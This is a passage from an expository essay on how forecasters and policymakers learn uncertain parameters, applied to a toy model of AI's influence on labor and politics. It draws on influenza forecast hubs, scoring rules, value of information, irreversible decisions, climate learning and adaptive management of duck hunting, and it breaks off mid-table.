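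Real data have since supported the general finding that more soundings help. Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Impact Study of Increased Radio Occultation Observations during the ROMEX Period*, compared forecasts made with different numbers of real soundings. At one altitude, 20,000 soundings a day reduced the error in six-hour temperature forecasts by 5.3% compared with none, and 35,000 reduced it by 6.8%. The benefit grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of soundings. But some biases in the lower stratosphere also grew, and the cause is still unclear. Adding more data of the same kind to a societal model could also increase some of its biases.

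### Where to watch for influenza

Disease surveillance is closer to the societal problem because health agencies can't monitor every place equally well. In *Optimizing respiratory virus surveillance networks using uncertainty propagation*, Pei, Teng and colleagues (2021) used data from nine influenza seasons in 35 US states. They chose the states whose data would best limit the growth of uncertainty in a transmission model. In most cases, this gave better one-week forecasts than choosing the states with the most people or commuters.

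In a later simulation of 20 outbreaks across 3,108 counties, forecasts improved little once forecasters observed more than 10% of the counties. That figure may be too optimistic, because the same transmission model generated the outbreaks and made the forecasts. The state-level result is stronger evidence because it used real outbreaks.

A good surveillance network avoids sites whose data largely overlap. In *Optimizing Provider Recruitment for Influenza Surveillance Networks*, Scarpino, Dimitrov and Meyers (2012) redesigned the Texas network and found that only two of the first ten sites their method chose were in major population centers. Influenza rises and falls together in the large Texas cities, so data from a second city add little. Similarly, if we already track AI companies' lobbying, another count of it would add less than an initial measure of what governments do.

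Adding more sites can also make predictions worse. In the Texas study, forecasts stopped improving at around 100 sites, probably because the researchers had only 222 weeks of history to fit the model. A decade of quarterly societal data has 40 points, so a modeler who estimates a separate weight for every new indicator will reach this limit with far fewer indicators.

### Expected information gain

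A full OSSE takes a lot of work for a large model. For indicators that already exist, *Use of observing system simulation experiments in the United States* suggests also calculating how sensitive forecasts are to each observation. For new ones, Dennis Lindley proposed a simpler measure in 1956, the expected reduction in uncertainty about a quantity. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, the gain in bits is

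gain = log2(standard deviation before / standard deviation after)

A gain of one bit therefore means halving the standard deviation. In the ensemble Kalman example, one reading of p reduces the standard deviation of k2 from 0.05 to 0.041, a gain of 0.28 bits. A second reading with independent error adds about 0.20 bits, while a copy of the first reading adds nothing. The modeler can calculate these gains before collecting any data, because in a linear model the new standard deviation doesn't depend on the reading's value.

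The same arithmetic gives a rough learning time. Suppose the goal is to reduce the standard deviation of k2 from 0.05 to 0.02. Treat each annual reading as a separate measurement of that year's push on politics, with e at 0.5 and independent errors. As before, process noise and observation error have a combined variance of 0.0013. Precision, which is 1 divided by the variance, adds up from one reading to the next:

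precision needed = 1/0.02² − 1/0.05² = 2,100

precision per reading = 0.5² / 0.0013 = 192

readings needed = 2,100 / 192 = 10.9, or about 11

The full filter reached a standard deviation of 0.019 in only five years because the effect of k2 accumulates in p. However, that required knowing where p started, how fast it fades, and that nothing else was driving it. If something unknown were also driving p, even 11 years would be far too few. The simple count is most useful for comparing indicators.

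| Political data collected each year | Error of the yearly average | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| One reading with error 0.06 | 0.06 | 34 |
| Four quarterly readings with error 0.06 | 0.03 | 11 |
| The same four, plus a shared bias of 0.03 | 0.042 | Never |
| Two independent annual readings with error 0.03 | 0.021 | 8 |
| A perfect reading | 0 | 4 |

Four quarterly readings equal one annual reading with half the error, because 0.06 / √4 = 0.03. A definitional bias that all of them share, with a standard deviation of 0.03, raises the total error to √(0.03² + 0.03²) = 0.042. If the modeler entered 0.042 as an independent error, the target would seem to be 19 years away. But as with the labor share, more years of data never remove a shared bias. In this count, a bias of 0.03 in the measured push is an error of 0.06 in k2, so even with unlimited data and the prior's help, the standard deviation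 would stop falling at 0.038. (A constant bias in the level of p would again do less harm.)

### The value of information for a decision

Bits don't measure whether the information would change a decision. Suppose adopting a safeguard means a loss of 4 units, and a self-reinforcing loop without it would mean a loss of 10. With k1 and k3 at 0.10 and the prior for k2 at 0.10 ± 0.05, the probability of such a loop is 50%. Without more data, a legislature should adopt the safeguard, because a loss of 4 is less than the expected loss of 5 without it.

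If the legislature knew k2 exactly, it would pay for the safeguard only when needed, and the expected cost would fall to 2. Perfect information is therefore worth 2 units, so no indicator of k2 can be worth more. One reading at e = 0.5 is worth about 0.5, and 11 readings are worth about 1.4, ignoring any harm done while the legislature waits.

If the safeguard cost only 1 unit, the first reading would be worth about 0.01, because hardly any result would lead the legislature to do without it. The information gain is 0.28 bits in both cases. Funding for an indicator should therefore depend on whether it could change a decision, and deciding on a cheap safeguard may not require better data.

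### Four candidate indicators

The website *Tracking AI Influence* already gathers measures of AI's influence on the economy, culture and social systems, so a modeler should check it before paying for anything new. The table compares four possible new indicators. I guessed their dates and costs from the staff and samples each would need. I ranked them by reasoning from the toy model, so the ranking is not a finding about real indicators.

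| Rank and candidate | What it informs | Possible start | Rough yearly cost | Could firms game it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Audits of delegated government decisions | k2 and k3, through p | 2028 | $4 million | Partly, by withholding records |
| 2. Linked data on AI use and wages | u directly, k1 and k2 through e | 2028, with older records | $2 million | With difficulty |
| 3. Panel surveys of reliance | k3 and k1, through c | 2027 | $1 million | With difficulty |
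| 4. Contacts between officials and AI firms | Part of k2 | 2027 where officials publish meetings | $0.6 million | Easily |

Audits come first because politics has the weakest data. If lobbying reports give one reading of p a year with an error of 0.06, learning k2 takes 34 years in the simple count. Adding an independent audit with an error of 0.03 reduces this to 10 years. Auditors would draw a random sample of decisions on benefits, taxes or licenses and find out whether an official could have overruled the AI. Because an official may sign everything, a better test than checking for signatures would be for auditors to insert some recommendations known to be wrong, with safeguards for the people affected, and count how many the officials catch.

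The cost is based on 2,000 decisions, with 20 hours of work on each at $100 an hour. Such audits would also measure the unused capacity and delegation in Sahoo's equation. They would still have a definitional bias, because voters can keep control of the rules even if software applies them.

The agency could link firms' answers about AI use to payroll records to see whether pay falls after a firm adopts AI, though firms that adopt it may already differ from others. Payroll records are hard to falsify, but a firm could move work to contractors, which would make the change harder to see.

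These data would also help with the biggest weakness of the learning times above, which is that they all assume e is already 0.5. At e = 0.03, the 11-year learning time becomes about 3,000 years. Comparing places would be faster. Suppose 50 states have values of e that average 0.03 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and each state has its own reading of p with the same combined variance of 0.0013. The comparison would then take about 140 years, or 22 if the standard deviation of e were 0.05. It would also cancel any push or bias that all the states share. A modeler would need linked data and audits for every state, so the audit budget would have to be much larger than $4 million.

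A panel survey would repeatedly ask the same people how often they use AI and test how well they manage without it. With 5,000 people, four rounds a year and $50 per interview, it would cost $1 million a year. AI companies couldn't choose the respondents, though they could change people's habits by putting AI answers into products by default. The panel ranks third because k3 depends on p, which is also small so far. At p = 0.05, the simple count gives about 1,100 years for k3.

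Records of contacts cost little to collect, and the British government and the European Commission already publish some meetings. But they cover only one step between money and influence. Kim and colleagues distinguish between an actor's resources, the means of using them, and how much this changes what others do. Lobbying totals measure resources and meeting records measure means, but k2 depends on how much others change what they do. Companies could also keep contacts out of the register by working through trade associations or calling officials privately.

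An indicator that can't be reconstructed later may be worth starting before a better one that can. If an agency keeps its payroll records, it can link them in 2030 and still recover what happened in 2026. But nobody can go back and test how well people managed without AI in 2027, so even a small panel that tests this is worth starting early.

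## How influenza forecasters test their models in real time

Influenza forecasters have carried out almost all of the procedure described so far, and theirs is the best-documented case outside weather forecasting. They run a small epidemic model, correct it every week with imperfect data, and publish forecasts before anyone knows the outcome. For more than a decade they have scored those forecasts against each other and against a very simple rule.

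### An epidemic model corrected every week

The work began with a conversation between Jeffrey Shaman, who studied how humidity affects influenza, and Alicia Karspeck, an atmospheric scientist who suggested borrowing data assimilation from weather forecasting. UCAR's *Flu outbreaks predicted with weather forecast techniques* (2012), a release from the consortium behind Karspeck's laboratory, describes their first test. Using New York City data for the winters of 2003–04 to 2008–09, they could predict an outbreak's peak more than seven weeks ahead. But the test was retrospective, done when they already had the data for every winter.

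Their model divides a city of N people into S who can catch influenza, I who are infectious, and the rest, who are immune for now:

dS/dt = (N − S − I)/L − β(t) × S × I/N − α

dI/dt = β(t) × S × I/N − I/D + α

L is how long immunity lasts, D is how long a person stays infectious, and α is a trickle of infections brought in by travelers. The contact rate β(t) is R0(t)/D, where R0 is the number of people an infectious person would infect if nobody were immune. R0 is higher in dry air:

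R0(t) = R0min + (R0max − R0min) × e^(−180 q(t))

Here q is specific humidity, the mass of water vapor per unit mass of air. Suppose R0min is 1.2, R0max is 2.5 and 60% of people are susceptible. On a dry winter day with q at 0.004, R0 is 1.83, so each case causes 1.83 × 0.6 = 1.10 new cases and the outbreak grows. On a summer day with q at 0.012, each case causes 0.81 new cases and the outbreak shrinks.

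Each forecast starts with 200 model runs with different values of S, I, L, D, R0min and R0max. Every week, a deterministic ensemble Kalman filter adjusts all six to fit the latest estimate of new infections. Nobody measures S, the number of susceptible people, but as with k2 earlier, the filter can correct it because runs with a higher S forecast more infections. After the update, the forecasters continue the runs without new data and record when infections peak in each one.

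Including humidity improved forecasts less than the model's design suggests. Shaman, Kandula and colleagues (2017), in *The use of ambient humidity conditions to improve influenza forecast*, compared retrospective forecasts for 95 cities with and without humidity. Including it made 3.8% more forecasts of the peak week accurate at leads of one to four weeks. Average humidity for the time of year generally worked better than daily observed humidity.

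### The first season in real time

Forecasters ran the first live test in the winter of 2012–13. *Week 49 Influenza Forecast for the 2012-2013 U.S. Season* (Shaman, Karspeck and Lipsitch, 2012) presented a forecast made on December 14, before influenza had peaked in most cities. *Real-Time Influenza Forecasts during the 2012–2013 Season* (Shaman, Karspeck and colleagues, 2013) gives the full results and covers 108 US cities.

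A forecast counted as accurate if the peak week it predicted most often was within one week of the observed peak. The share of accurate forecasts rose from 19% early in the season to 74% late in the season. In the last week of December, when most cities had not yet peaked, it was 63%, nearly twice the share for the best method based on resampling past seasons. Some forecasts were reliable up to nine weeks ahead, but the filter never predicted Chicago, Phoenix or New Orleans well.

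The researchers could also estimate how much to trust each forecast. In retrospective forecasts for seven earlier seasons, the predicted peak week was more often right when the 200 runs agreed closely. During the live season, forecasts of a peak four to six weeks away were about as accurate as expected from this relationship. Forecasts that the peak had already passed were less accurate than expected.

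The problem came partly from the data. City-level estimates came from Google Flu Trends, which inferred illness from web searches. The forecasters multiplied these estimates by the share of patients in the wider region who tested positive for influenza, and then by a scaling factor to estimate infections in the whole population. This conversion, called an observation operator, went wrong in January 2013, when heavy news coverage probably led healthy people to search for influenza. In 17 cities, the scaled total of infections for the season exceeded the model's population.

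Shaman and colleagues compared the Google-based figures with ones based on data from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in ten large regions. In early 2013, the Google-based figures averaged 2.2 times the CDC-based ones. Influenza peaked in the last week of December in nine of the ten regions according to the CDC data, while the Google-based peaks came one to four weeks into January. So some of the city forecasts scored as accurate had predicted a peak in the search data that came after the real one.

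The choice of scaling factor is another reason for caution. The team ran forecasts with several values and focused on a low one, 2.5, once the season had proved severe. This was sensible, and they archived the other versions, but the published accuracy is for a setting they had not committed to at the start. The filter's parameter estimates also often looked slightly too high, perhaps because the model included one strain of influenza while four were circulating in the country.

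### Forecast hubs

In the early 2010s, most influenza modelers published their results months or years after a season, according to the workshop report *Redefining pandemic preparedness*. They also predicted different things and measured success differently, so nobody could compare their results. CDC responded with an open challenge for the 2013–14 season. *Results from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's Predict the 2013–2014 Influenza Season Challenge* reports that nine teams submitted 13 forecasts in early December, and only one predicted the peak to within a week.

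The challenge became FluSight, which CDC has run every season since except 2020–21. It is now a forecast hub, a shared system in which every team predicts the same quantities, by the same deadline, in the same file format. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (Mathis, Webber and colleagues, 2024) describes the rules for those two seasons. Each week, teams forecast hospital admissions one to four weeks ahead for the country, the 50 states, Washington, D.C., and Puerto Rico. Each forecast consisted of 23 quantiles. A 0.975 quantile of 200, for example, means a 97.5% chance that admissions will be 200 or fewer. The files are public, so a team can't revise an old forecast unnoticed.

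CDC adds two forecasts of its own. The baseline predicts that next week will look like last week, with a range based on past weekly changes. The ensemble takes the median of the teams' forecasts at each quantile.

### Scoring a forecast

Hubs mostly use the weighted interval score (WIS), since the logarithmic score of earlier challenges needs a full probability distribution. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain how to apply it to epidemics. Each interval, running from l to u, gets a score with a penalty if the outcome y falls outside:

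interval score = (u − l) + (2/a) × (distance from y to the interval)

Here a is 0.5 for a 50% interval and 0.05 for a 95% interval, so a miss outside the 95% interval has a much larger penalty. For a forecast with K intervals and a median m,

WIS = [0.5 × |y − m| + sum of (a/2) × interval score] / (K + 0.5)

Lower is better. The 23 quantiles make a median and 11 intervals, but two intervals are enough for an example. Suppose two teams both predict a median of 100 admissions. The cautious team's 50% interval is 80–130 and its 95% interval is 50–200. The confident team's are 95–105 and 85–115. If the outcome is 150, the cautious team's score is

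[0.5 × 50 + 0.25 × (50 + 4 × 20) + 0.025 × 150] / 2.5 = 24.5

| Outcome | Cautious team's WIS | Confident team's WIS |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 8.5 | 5.3 |
| 150 | 24.5 | 43.3 |
| 220 | 74.5 | 113.3 |

The confident team scores better if admissions change little, but much worse if they jump. Evaluators usually divide a model's weighted interval score (WIS) by the baseline's to get a relative WIS, which is below 1 when the model beats the baseline.

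They also report coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside an interval. A 95% interval should contain the outcome 95% of the time. Coverage is easy to understand, but a team can get perfect coverage with a useless forecast by always predicting between zero and a million admissions.

### How well the ensembles did

Reich, Brooks and colleagues (2019) compared the models of five research groups in *A collaborative multiyear, multimodel assessment of seasonal influenza forecasting* and found that many beat a baseline built from past seasons. Inaccuracies in the data available at the time were a major obstacle.

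The largest test came with the COVID-19 pandemic. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub opened in April 2020. In *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (2022), Cramer, Ray and colleagues scored 79 weeks of the Hub's death forecasts. Of the 28 models they evaluated, 18 beat the baseline. The ensemble had the best overall score and was the only model to beat the baseline in every location. It ranked in the top half of the models for more than three quarters of outcomes, even though it produced the best forecast less often than any other model.

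| Forecasts | Ensemble's rank | Relative WIS | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 deaths, 2020–21 | 1st | 0.61 | 90% |
| Influenza admissions, 2021–22 | 2nd | 0.82 | 86% |
| Influenza admissions, 2022–23 | 5th | 0.77 | 81% |
| Influenza admissions, 2023–24 | 2nd | Below 1 | Above 90% |

The two middle rows come from Mathis and colleagues, and the last comes from CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation*. Counting the ensemble, only six of 23 models beat the baseline in 2021–22, and 12 of 18 did in 2022–23.

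The forecasts did worse in some weeks than the season averages suggest. In late November 2022, as admissions climbed steeply, the ensemble's 95% intervals for one week ahead contained only 29% of outcomes. The intervals for four weeks ahead contained 15% in their worst week. In 2023–24, coverage was lowest at the peak. The COVID-19 models had the same weakness, generally predicting too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. *Collaborative efforts to forecast seasonal influenza in the United States, 2015–2016* had already found that short-term skill was lowest around the peak, when forecasts are probably most useful.

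When every team extrapolates recent growth, they all overshoot once growth stops, and so does the ensemble's median. According to Mathis and colleagues, only one entry kept the coverage of its 95% prediction intervals above 80% through the rise and peak of late 2022. That entry, labeled "humanjudgment", hadn't met the requirements for the full-season evaluation.

Accuracy also fell the further ahead the forecasts went. Cramer and colleagues found about 76% more error four weeks ahead than one week ahead. For the two teams that forecast deaths in all 50 states 20 weeks ahead, the error at 20 weeks was 2.9 to 4 times the error at one week. Much of the increase came from forecasts that didn't allow for new waves.

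### Recent seasons and AI-written models

*A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten seasons of results, up to 2024–25. The ensemble was among the top forecasts every year, and the review found that no type of model was consistently best.

A model's rank in one season is weak evidence of its rank in the next. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026) describes Influpaint, which adapts the technique behind AI image generators to fill in the rest of an epidemic curve. Influpaint ranked 24th of 27 models in 2023–24. After its developers improved it, it ranked first of 36 in 2024–25 by average WIS, but 11th by relative WIS. Delphi's *season summary 2025*, from a forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University, lists a different model, PSI-PROF, as the best by WIS that season, with 128.6 against the ensemble's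 140.8. Absolute scores depend heavily on which places and weeks an evaluator includes, so a hub should set those rules before the season starts.

AI systems can also write forecasting programs. In *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün and colleagues, 2025), a language model wrote and rewrote code while a search procedure selected which versions to develop further. In a retrospective test on COVID-19 admissions for 2024–25, the resulting forecasting model had an average WIS of 26, compared with 29 for the official ensemble.

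Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, traced nearly all of this 11% improvement to revised data. The official ensemble had used the figures published each week, while the AI-written model had used corrected ones. The two were equally accurate when the most recent figure was later revised by 1% or less. When it was revised by more than a quarter, the AI-written model appeared 31% better. The nine cases with the largest revisions, out of 1,430, accounted for a fifth of the total gain.

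In a fair test during the 2025–26 season, a revised version of the system submitted its forecasts to the hubs before the deadlines and topped the leaderboards for all three diseases it covered. The approach was good, although the retrospective score was an inaccurate measure of the size of its advantage in 2024–25.

The hub is still growing. Forty-three groups contributed 53 forecasts to CDC's *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions* (2026), published on December 2. The ensemble predicted between 14,200 and 53,300 admissions in the week ending December 19. The top of that range is almost four times the bottom, even though the week was less than three weeks away and flu returns every winter.

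### Scenarios that depend on policy

A forecast of what will happen has to allow for what governments and the public might do. The COVID-19 hub asked teams for such "unconditional" forecasts, but most models assumed a particular course of policy and behavior. Only seven of the 28 explicitly assumed that behavior such as social distancing would change.

In scenario hubs, organizers specify the assumptions instead. They usually define four scenarios by combining two possibilities for each of two uncertain factors, and each team projects all four several months ahead. Signature Science, a company that takes part in FluSight, describes an influenza round that combined high or low vaccine effectiveness with optimistic or pessimistic assumptions about prior immunity. One of the two factors can also be a policy, such as a vaccination campaign.

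For the three-index model, the policy could be the cap on corporate donations from the earlier example, assumed here to halve k2 from 0.12 to 0.06. The other uncertainty could be the speed of AI adoption. For simplicity, e stays at 0.3 if adoption is fast and 0.1 if it is slow, and p starts at 0.05. The table shows p after five years.

| | No cap | Cap |
|---|---|---|
| Fast adoption | 0.177 | 0.103 |
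| Slow adoption | 0.079 | 0.054 |

If adoption is fast, the cap lowers p from 0.177 to 0.103, and a legislature wants to know that difference of 0.074. But later data can't test the difference directly, because only one of the four scenarios can happen. If the legislature passes the cap, the data can test the 0.103 but not the 0.177. Even the 0.103 may fail for an unrelated reason, such as adoption at a speed between the two assumed. CDC released scenarios for the 2024–25 respiratory season in August 2024 and later compared them with what happened, but its *2024-2025 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* stresses that they were never meant as predictions.

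### A hub for AI-era indicators

Most of the hub's rules would transfer easily. An organizer could ask teams to forecast the next four quarterly values of the labor share, set a deadline before each release, and archive the forecasts publicly. The baseline forecast would repeat the last quarter's value. Teams could enter the rival models with a trend or a backlash. The organizer would decide in advance which vintage of the data to score the forecasts against.

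The main difficulty for a labor share model is that it would get few scores. Each model in the COVID-19 study had up to 17,006 outcomes to predict in about a year and a half. A labor share model with four horizons and four releases a year would have 16 a year, and the errors at different horizons overlap. Suppose a model's score is on average 20% better than the baseline's, and the difference varies from quarter to quarter with a standard deviation of 80% of the baseline's score. The average advantage would take 64 quarters, or 16 years, to reach two standard errors. With comparable figures for 50 states, it would still take about eight years if the states' results had a correlation of 0.5.

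Influenza forecasters knew how far to trust close agreement among their 200 runs because they had checked it on seven past seasons. The AI transition happens once, so a societal modeler can check a filter's confidence only on ordinary quarters. Good coverage in those quarters would be only weakly reassuring, since influenza ensembles also had good coverage in quiet weeks.

Expert panels already forecast some of AI's social effects. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys computer scientists, economists, policy experts and people in the AI industry. It also surveys superforecasters, who have strong records on earlier questions. The median expert expected people to use generative AI in 18% of US work hours in 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024. Many of the panel's questions concern 2030 or later, so those forecasts can't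 be scored for years.

Some questions from an earlier tournament by the same institute have resolved, though the best-known one is about what AI can do rather than its effect on society. In 2022, superforecasters gave about a 2% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and subject experts gave about 9%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, is 0.96 for the superforecasters and 0.83 for the experts, while a 50% forecast would have scored 0.25. One question isn't enough to establish who forecasts better, but both groups badly underestimated the speed of progress on this one. If experts' guesses about u have the same bias, a filter that starts from them will need a wide prior so that new data can correct it.

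## Acting before the couplings are known

In the running model, estimating k2 to a useful precision takes about 11 years of good political data, and a society may not have that long. For each of Sahoo's three scenarios, the table subtracts those 11 years from the time to the point of no return. It then subtracts another five years, assuming that a legislature takes three years to pass a safeguard and the safeguard takes two more to work.

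| Scenario | Years to threshold | Years left after learning k2 | Years left when the safeguard works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 40–50 | 29 to 39 | 24 to 34 |
| Baseline | 15–20 | 4 to 9 | −1 to 4 |
| Fast | 8–12 | −3 to 1 | −8 to −4 |

A negative number means that the threshold comes first. Neither set of figures is reliable, because Sahoo's parameters are placeholders and learning k2 would take far longer than 11 years as long as people have lost little economic influence. A government that waits for a precise estimate may therefore get it too late to use.

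### When to act

A legislature can make a reasonable decision without knowing k2. It should adopt a safeguard when

probability of a self-reinforcing loop > cost of acting / loss avoided

If the loss avoided is 1.5 times the cost, the threshold is 1 / 1.5, or 67%. In the ensemble Kalman example, the probability was 50% before the first reading and 74% after it, so the legislature should act only after the reading. If the loss avoided is five times the cost, the threshold is 20% and the legislature should act at once.

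With realistic uncertainty about k1 and k3, the same reading gave a probability of only 61%, which is too low to justify acting when the ratio is 1.5. When the ratio is five, the difference in probability doesn't change the decision. Arguing about the ratio may therefore be more useful than refining the probability.

The ratio should include only the loss that the safeguard would prevent. Suppose a runaway loop would do harm worth five times the cost of a donation cap, but companies can get around the cap so easily that it prevents only 40% of the harm. The ratio then falls from five to two, and the threshold rises from 20% to 50%.

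### Choices that are hard to reverse

The basic rule treats the decision as final. In practice, a legislature can often repeal a safeguard or adopt it later, when it knows more. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and work that Claude Henry published the same year analyzed this problem for choices such as whether to develop wild land. Developers who leave the land alone can still build later, but if they build now, nobody can restore it after learning what it was worth. The OECD defines quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

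Quasi-option value can favor early action or delay, depending on what is irreversible. Suppose a safeguard costs 4 units, 1 in the first five years and 3 later. If the loop runs away without the safeguard, the loss is 6, so the ratio of loss to cost is again 1.5. Suppose also that after five years everyone will know whether the loop feeds itself, and let P be today's probability that it does.

If five years without the safeguard would make the whole loss permanent, but the legislature can repeal the safeguard, the expected costs are

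act now: 1 + 3P

don't act: 6P

Acting is better when P is above 33%. The legislature pays 1 unit to keep its options open and pays the other 3 only if the danger turns out to be real.

Now suppose that the safeguard is permanent, so the legislature commits to all 4 units at once. The harm builds up slowly, and the same safeguard would still work in five years, with a loss of 1 unit in the meantime if the loop feeds itself:

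act now: 4

wait: P × (1 + 4) = 5P

In this case, acting now is better than waiting only when P is above 80%. With P at 74%, the legislature does better to wait, even though the basic rule favors the safeguard.

Policies can be irreversible for several reasons. One reason, which the OECD mentions, is equipment with only one use, such as fishing fleets. A government that built its own data centers to avoid depending on AI companies would have a similar problem. Breaking up a company is also hard to undo. A donation cap is much easier to repeal, which is a good reason to try it early.

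Both results depend on learning the truth within five years. If no useful information arrives in that time, both thresholds return to 67%. Slow learning therefore weakens the arguments for both waiting and a temporary trial.

### How long it takes to learn about the climate

Climate economists have studied this question for decades. *Bayesian learning, growth, and pollution* (Kelly and Kolstad, 1999) models a planner who learns about the climate from yearly temperatures while choosing how much to emit. Random weather obscures the signal, so the planner takes about 90 years to learn the heat capacity of the ocean.

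In *Learning and Climate Feedbacks*, Kelly and Tan (2013) found that a planner can rule out the worst cases long before estimating climate sensitivity precisely. Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming from a doubling of greenhouse gases. Estimating it to within 5% took 50 to 100 years. But if the true value was moderate, the planner could reject values 1.5°C or more above the initial estimate, with 99% confidence, in less than a decade. Learning was slower if the true value was high, which is when a warning matters most.

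Ruling out the worst cases was enough to change policy. A planner with no prospect of learning set initial emissions 38% lower than a planner who knew the climate sensitivity. With learning, the reduction was about 19%. The planner still guarded against extreme warming, but cut emissions less because there would be time to correct a mistake.

The running model gives a similar result for extreme values. Suppose that e is 0.5, nothing unknown is driving politics, and the readings match a true k2 of 0.10. Three annual readings would reduce the probability that k2 is above 0.20 from 2.3% to less than 0.1%. With k1 and k3 at 0.10, that would rule out losses that eventually grow by more than 2.6% a year. The legislature still wouldn't know whether slower losses feed themselves, because the threshold for that is a k2 of 0.10, in the middle of the remaining range.

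Kelly and Tan's planner also had an advantage that no societal modeler has. The equations were correct, and only one parameter was unknown.

### Acting in order to learn

A legislature can also produce data by acting. In 1960, the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum introduced dual control, in which an action both steers a system and reveals how it responds. A driver who taps the brakes on an icy road loses a little speed but learns how slippery the road is.

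Suppose e is 0.5 in all 50 US states, which also share an unknown push on politics, v. Data from these states can't separate k2 from v. But if half the states adopt a policy that lowers e to 0.3, comparing the two groups cancels the shared push. By the same simple count that gave the 11 years, estimating k2 to the same precision would then take about six years, or 87 years if the policy lowered e by only 0.05.

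Steering and learning can also conflict. A policy that held e near zero in every state would protect people well, but the resulting data would contain almost no information about k2. In *Solar Geoengineering Learning and Experimentation*, Kelly, Heutel and colleagues describe a similar conflict for proposals to cool the planet directly. They found that using the technology under current conditions would slow learning.

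Ecologists, notably C. S. Holling and Carl Walters, developed a practical form of these ideas called adaptive management. In passive adaptive management, officials choose the policy that looks best under current estimates and update the estimates as results come in. In active adaptive management, officials also choose policies to learn from the results, even if those results are somewhat worse at first.

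Staggered policies are the closest equivalent for a society. For example, states could introduce a donation cap in different years, in an order drawn by lot. This is fairly easy to defend if the government can't introduce the cap everywhere at once and every state gets it eventually.

While e is small, an experiment that would produce information quickly is much harder to defend. If e is 0.03 everywhere, a protective policy in half the states can lower it by 0.03 at most, and learning k2 would take more than 240 years. To learn it in six years, the government would have to let e rise to 0.23 in half the states, deliberately allowing millions of people to lose economic influence, perhaps permanently.

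Regional trials can also mislead, because companies can move money across state borders. Suppose a cap lowers p by 0.02 in the states that adopt it, and companies shift the money to other states, raising p there by 0.01. Comparing the two groups of states would then suggest that the cap lowers p by 0.03, but a nationwide cap would probably have a smaller effect.

### Three decades of duck-hunting rules

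Passive adaptive management has long been used to regulate duck hunting in the US. Each year, the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service chooses among restrictive, moderate and liberal seasons, which differ in length and in how many ducks each hunter may take. For mid-continent mallards, it aims to maximize the total harvest over the long run, which requires keeping the population healthy.

When the program began in 1995, biologists disagreed about whether hunting adds to other deaths or whether fewer ducks die of other causes when hunters kill more. They also disagreed about how strongly crowding reduces breeding. Two possible answers to each question gave four models, all with equal weights at first. The yearly cycle was:

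1. Choose the best season for the current number of ducks, the condition of their habitat and the model weights.
2. Use each model to predict the next breeding population.
3. Count the ducks, then raise the weights of the models that predicted well and lower the others.
4. Repeat with the new weights.

The table shows the combined weight of the two models on each side of a question. The agency revised the models extensively in 2002, so the early and late figures are not perfectly comparable.

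| Year | Hunting adds to other deaths | Crowding reduces breeding only weakly |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 50% | 50% |
| 2005 | 58% | 91% |
| 2008 | 62% | 85% |
| 2019 | 72% | Over 99% |

Ten years into the program, the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (2005) still called the evidence on hunting deaths "equivocal", and the Service (2008) later found only some preference for one side. The rise in probability from 50% to 72% over 24 years multiplied the odds by 2.6. In the ensemble Kalman example, a single political reading multiplied the odds of a self-reinforcing loop by 2.8, which suggests that the example greatly overstates how much can be learned from one reading.

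The agency could set a season without settling the dispute by choosing one that did well on average across the four models. But choosing this way may have slowed learning, because the data contain few comparisons between heavy and light hunting if the rules rarely change. The agency set liberal seasons for 2021 and 2024, for instance, and Ducks Unlimited's *Waterfowl Season Outlook* predicts another for 2027–28 even though mallard numbers are down.

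All four models also underpredicted the change in the population from 1998 to 1999, and the agency suspected that they all lacked some important factor. The agency also warns that a model can predict well for reasons that have little to do with its biology. The mallard program therefore has the same weakness as the rival models of k2, because the weights show only how the candidates compare with one another.

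The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service has since replaced the four models with a single state-space model that estimates how strongly hunting affects survival and how strongly crowding affects breeding (*Adaptive Harvest Management*, 2024). This is closer to estimating k2 directly than to choosing among a few fixed values.

### Why adaptive management often fails

Most attempts at adaptive management have gone worse than the mallard program. Walters (2007), in *Is Adaptive Management Helping to Solve Fisheries Problems?*, reviewed about 100 case studies and judged most of them failures because managers never carried out an experimental program. The few programs that went ahead had serious problems with monitoring. Walters attributes these failures to insufficient funding for monitoring, decision makers who would not admit uncertainty, and a shortage of people willing to do the hard work of running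 a program. *Adaptive management of biological systems*, a structured literature review, concludes that the approach has rarely improved biodiversity.

Lee (1999) cautions in *Appraising Adaptive Management* that lessons from adaptive management may come too late for prediction or control. This may happen even when a program runs properly.

Public participation can help, but it isn't enough by itself. In *New Paper Shows Participatory Adaptive Management Leads to Environmental Learning Outcomes*, a commentary on a more recent study, Walters reports that active policy tests involving the people affected did very well. But when a California law required an adaptive approach to marine protected areas, many groups helped choose the areas, but there was little commitment to the monitoring that would have shown whether they worked.

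Duck managers began with a clear objective, a few policies to choose from and regular surveys, and they still struggle to pay for the data. In the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Harvest Management Working Group Report* (2022), state representatives complain that the budget had been flat for over ten years and warn that weaker monitoring might force the agency to set stricter seasons. A program for AI would start in a worse position, because nobody yet surveys political influence and people disagree about what the program should achieve.

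### Writing a trigger in advance

A government can avoid some of this by deciding before the data arrive how it will respond. A trigger needs an indicator, a threshold, a response and someone who has to act. The following invented example, based on the audits proposed earlier, is for an agency that uses AI to decide benefit claims.

| Part of the trigger | Example |
|---|---|
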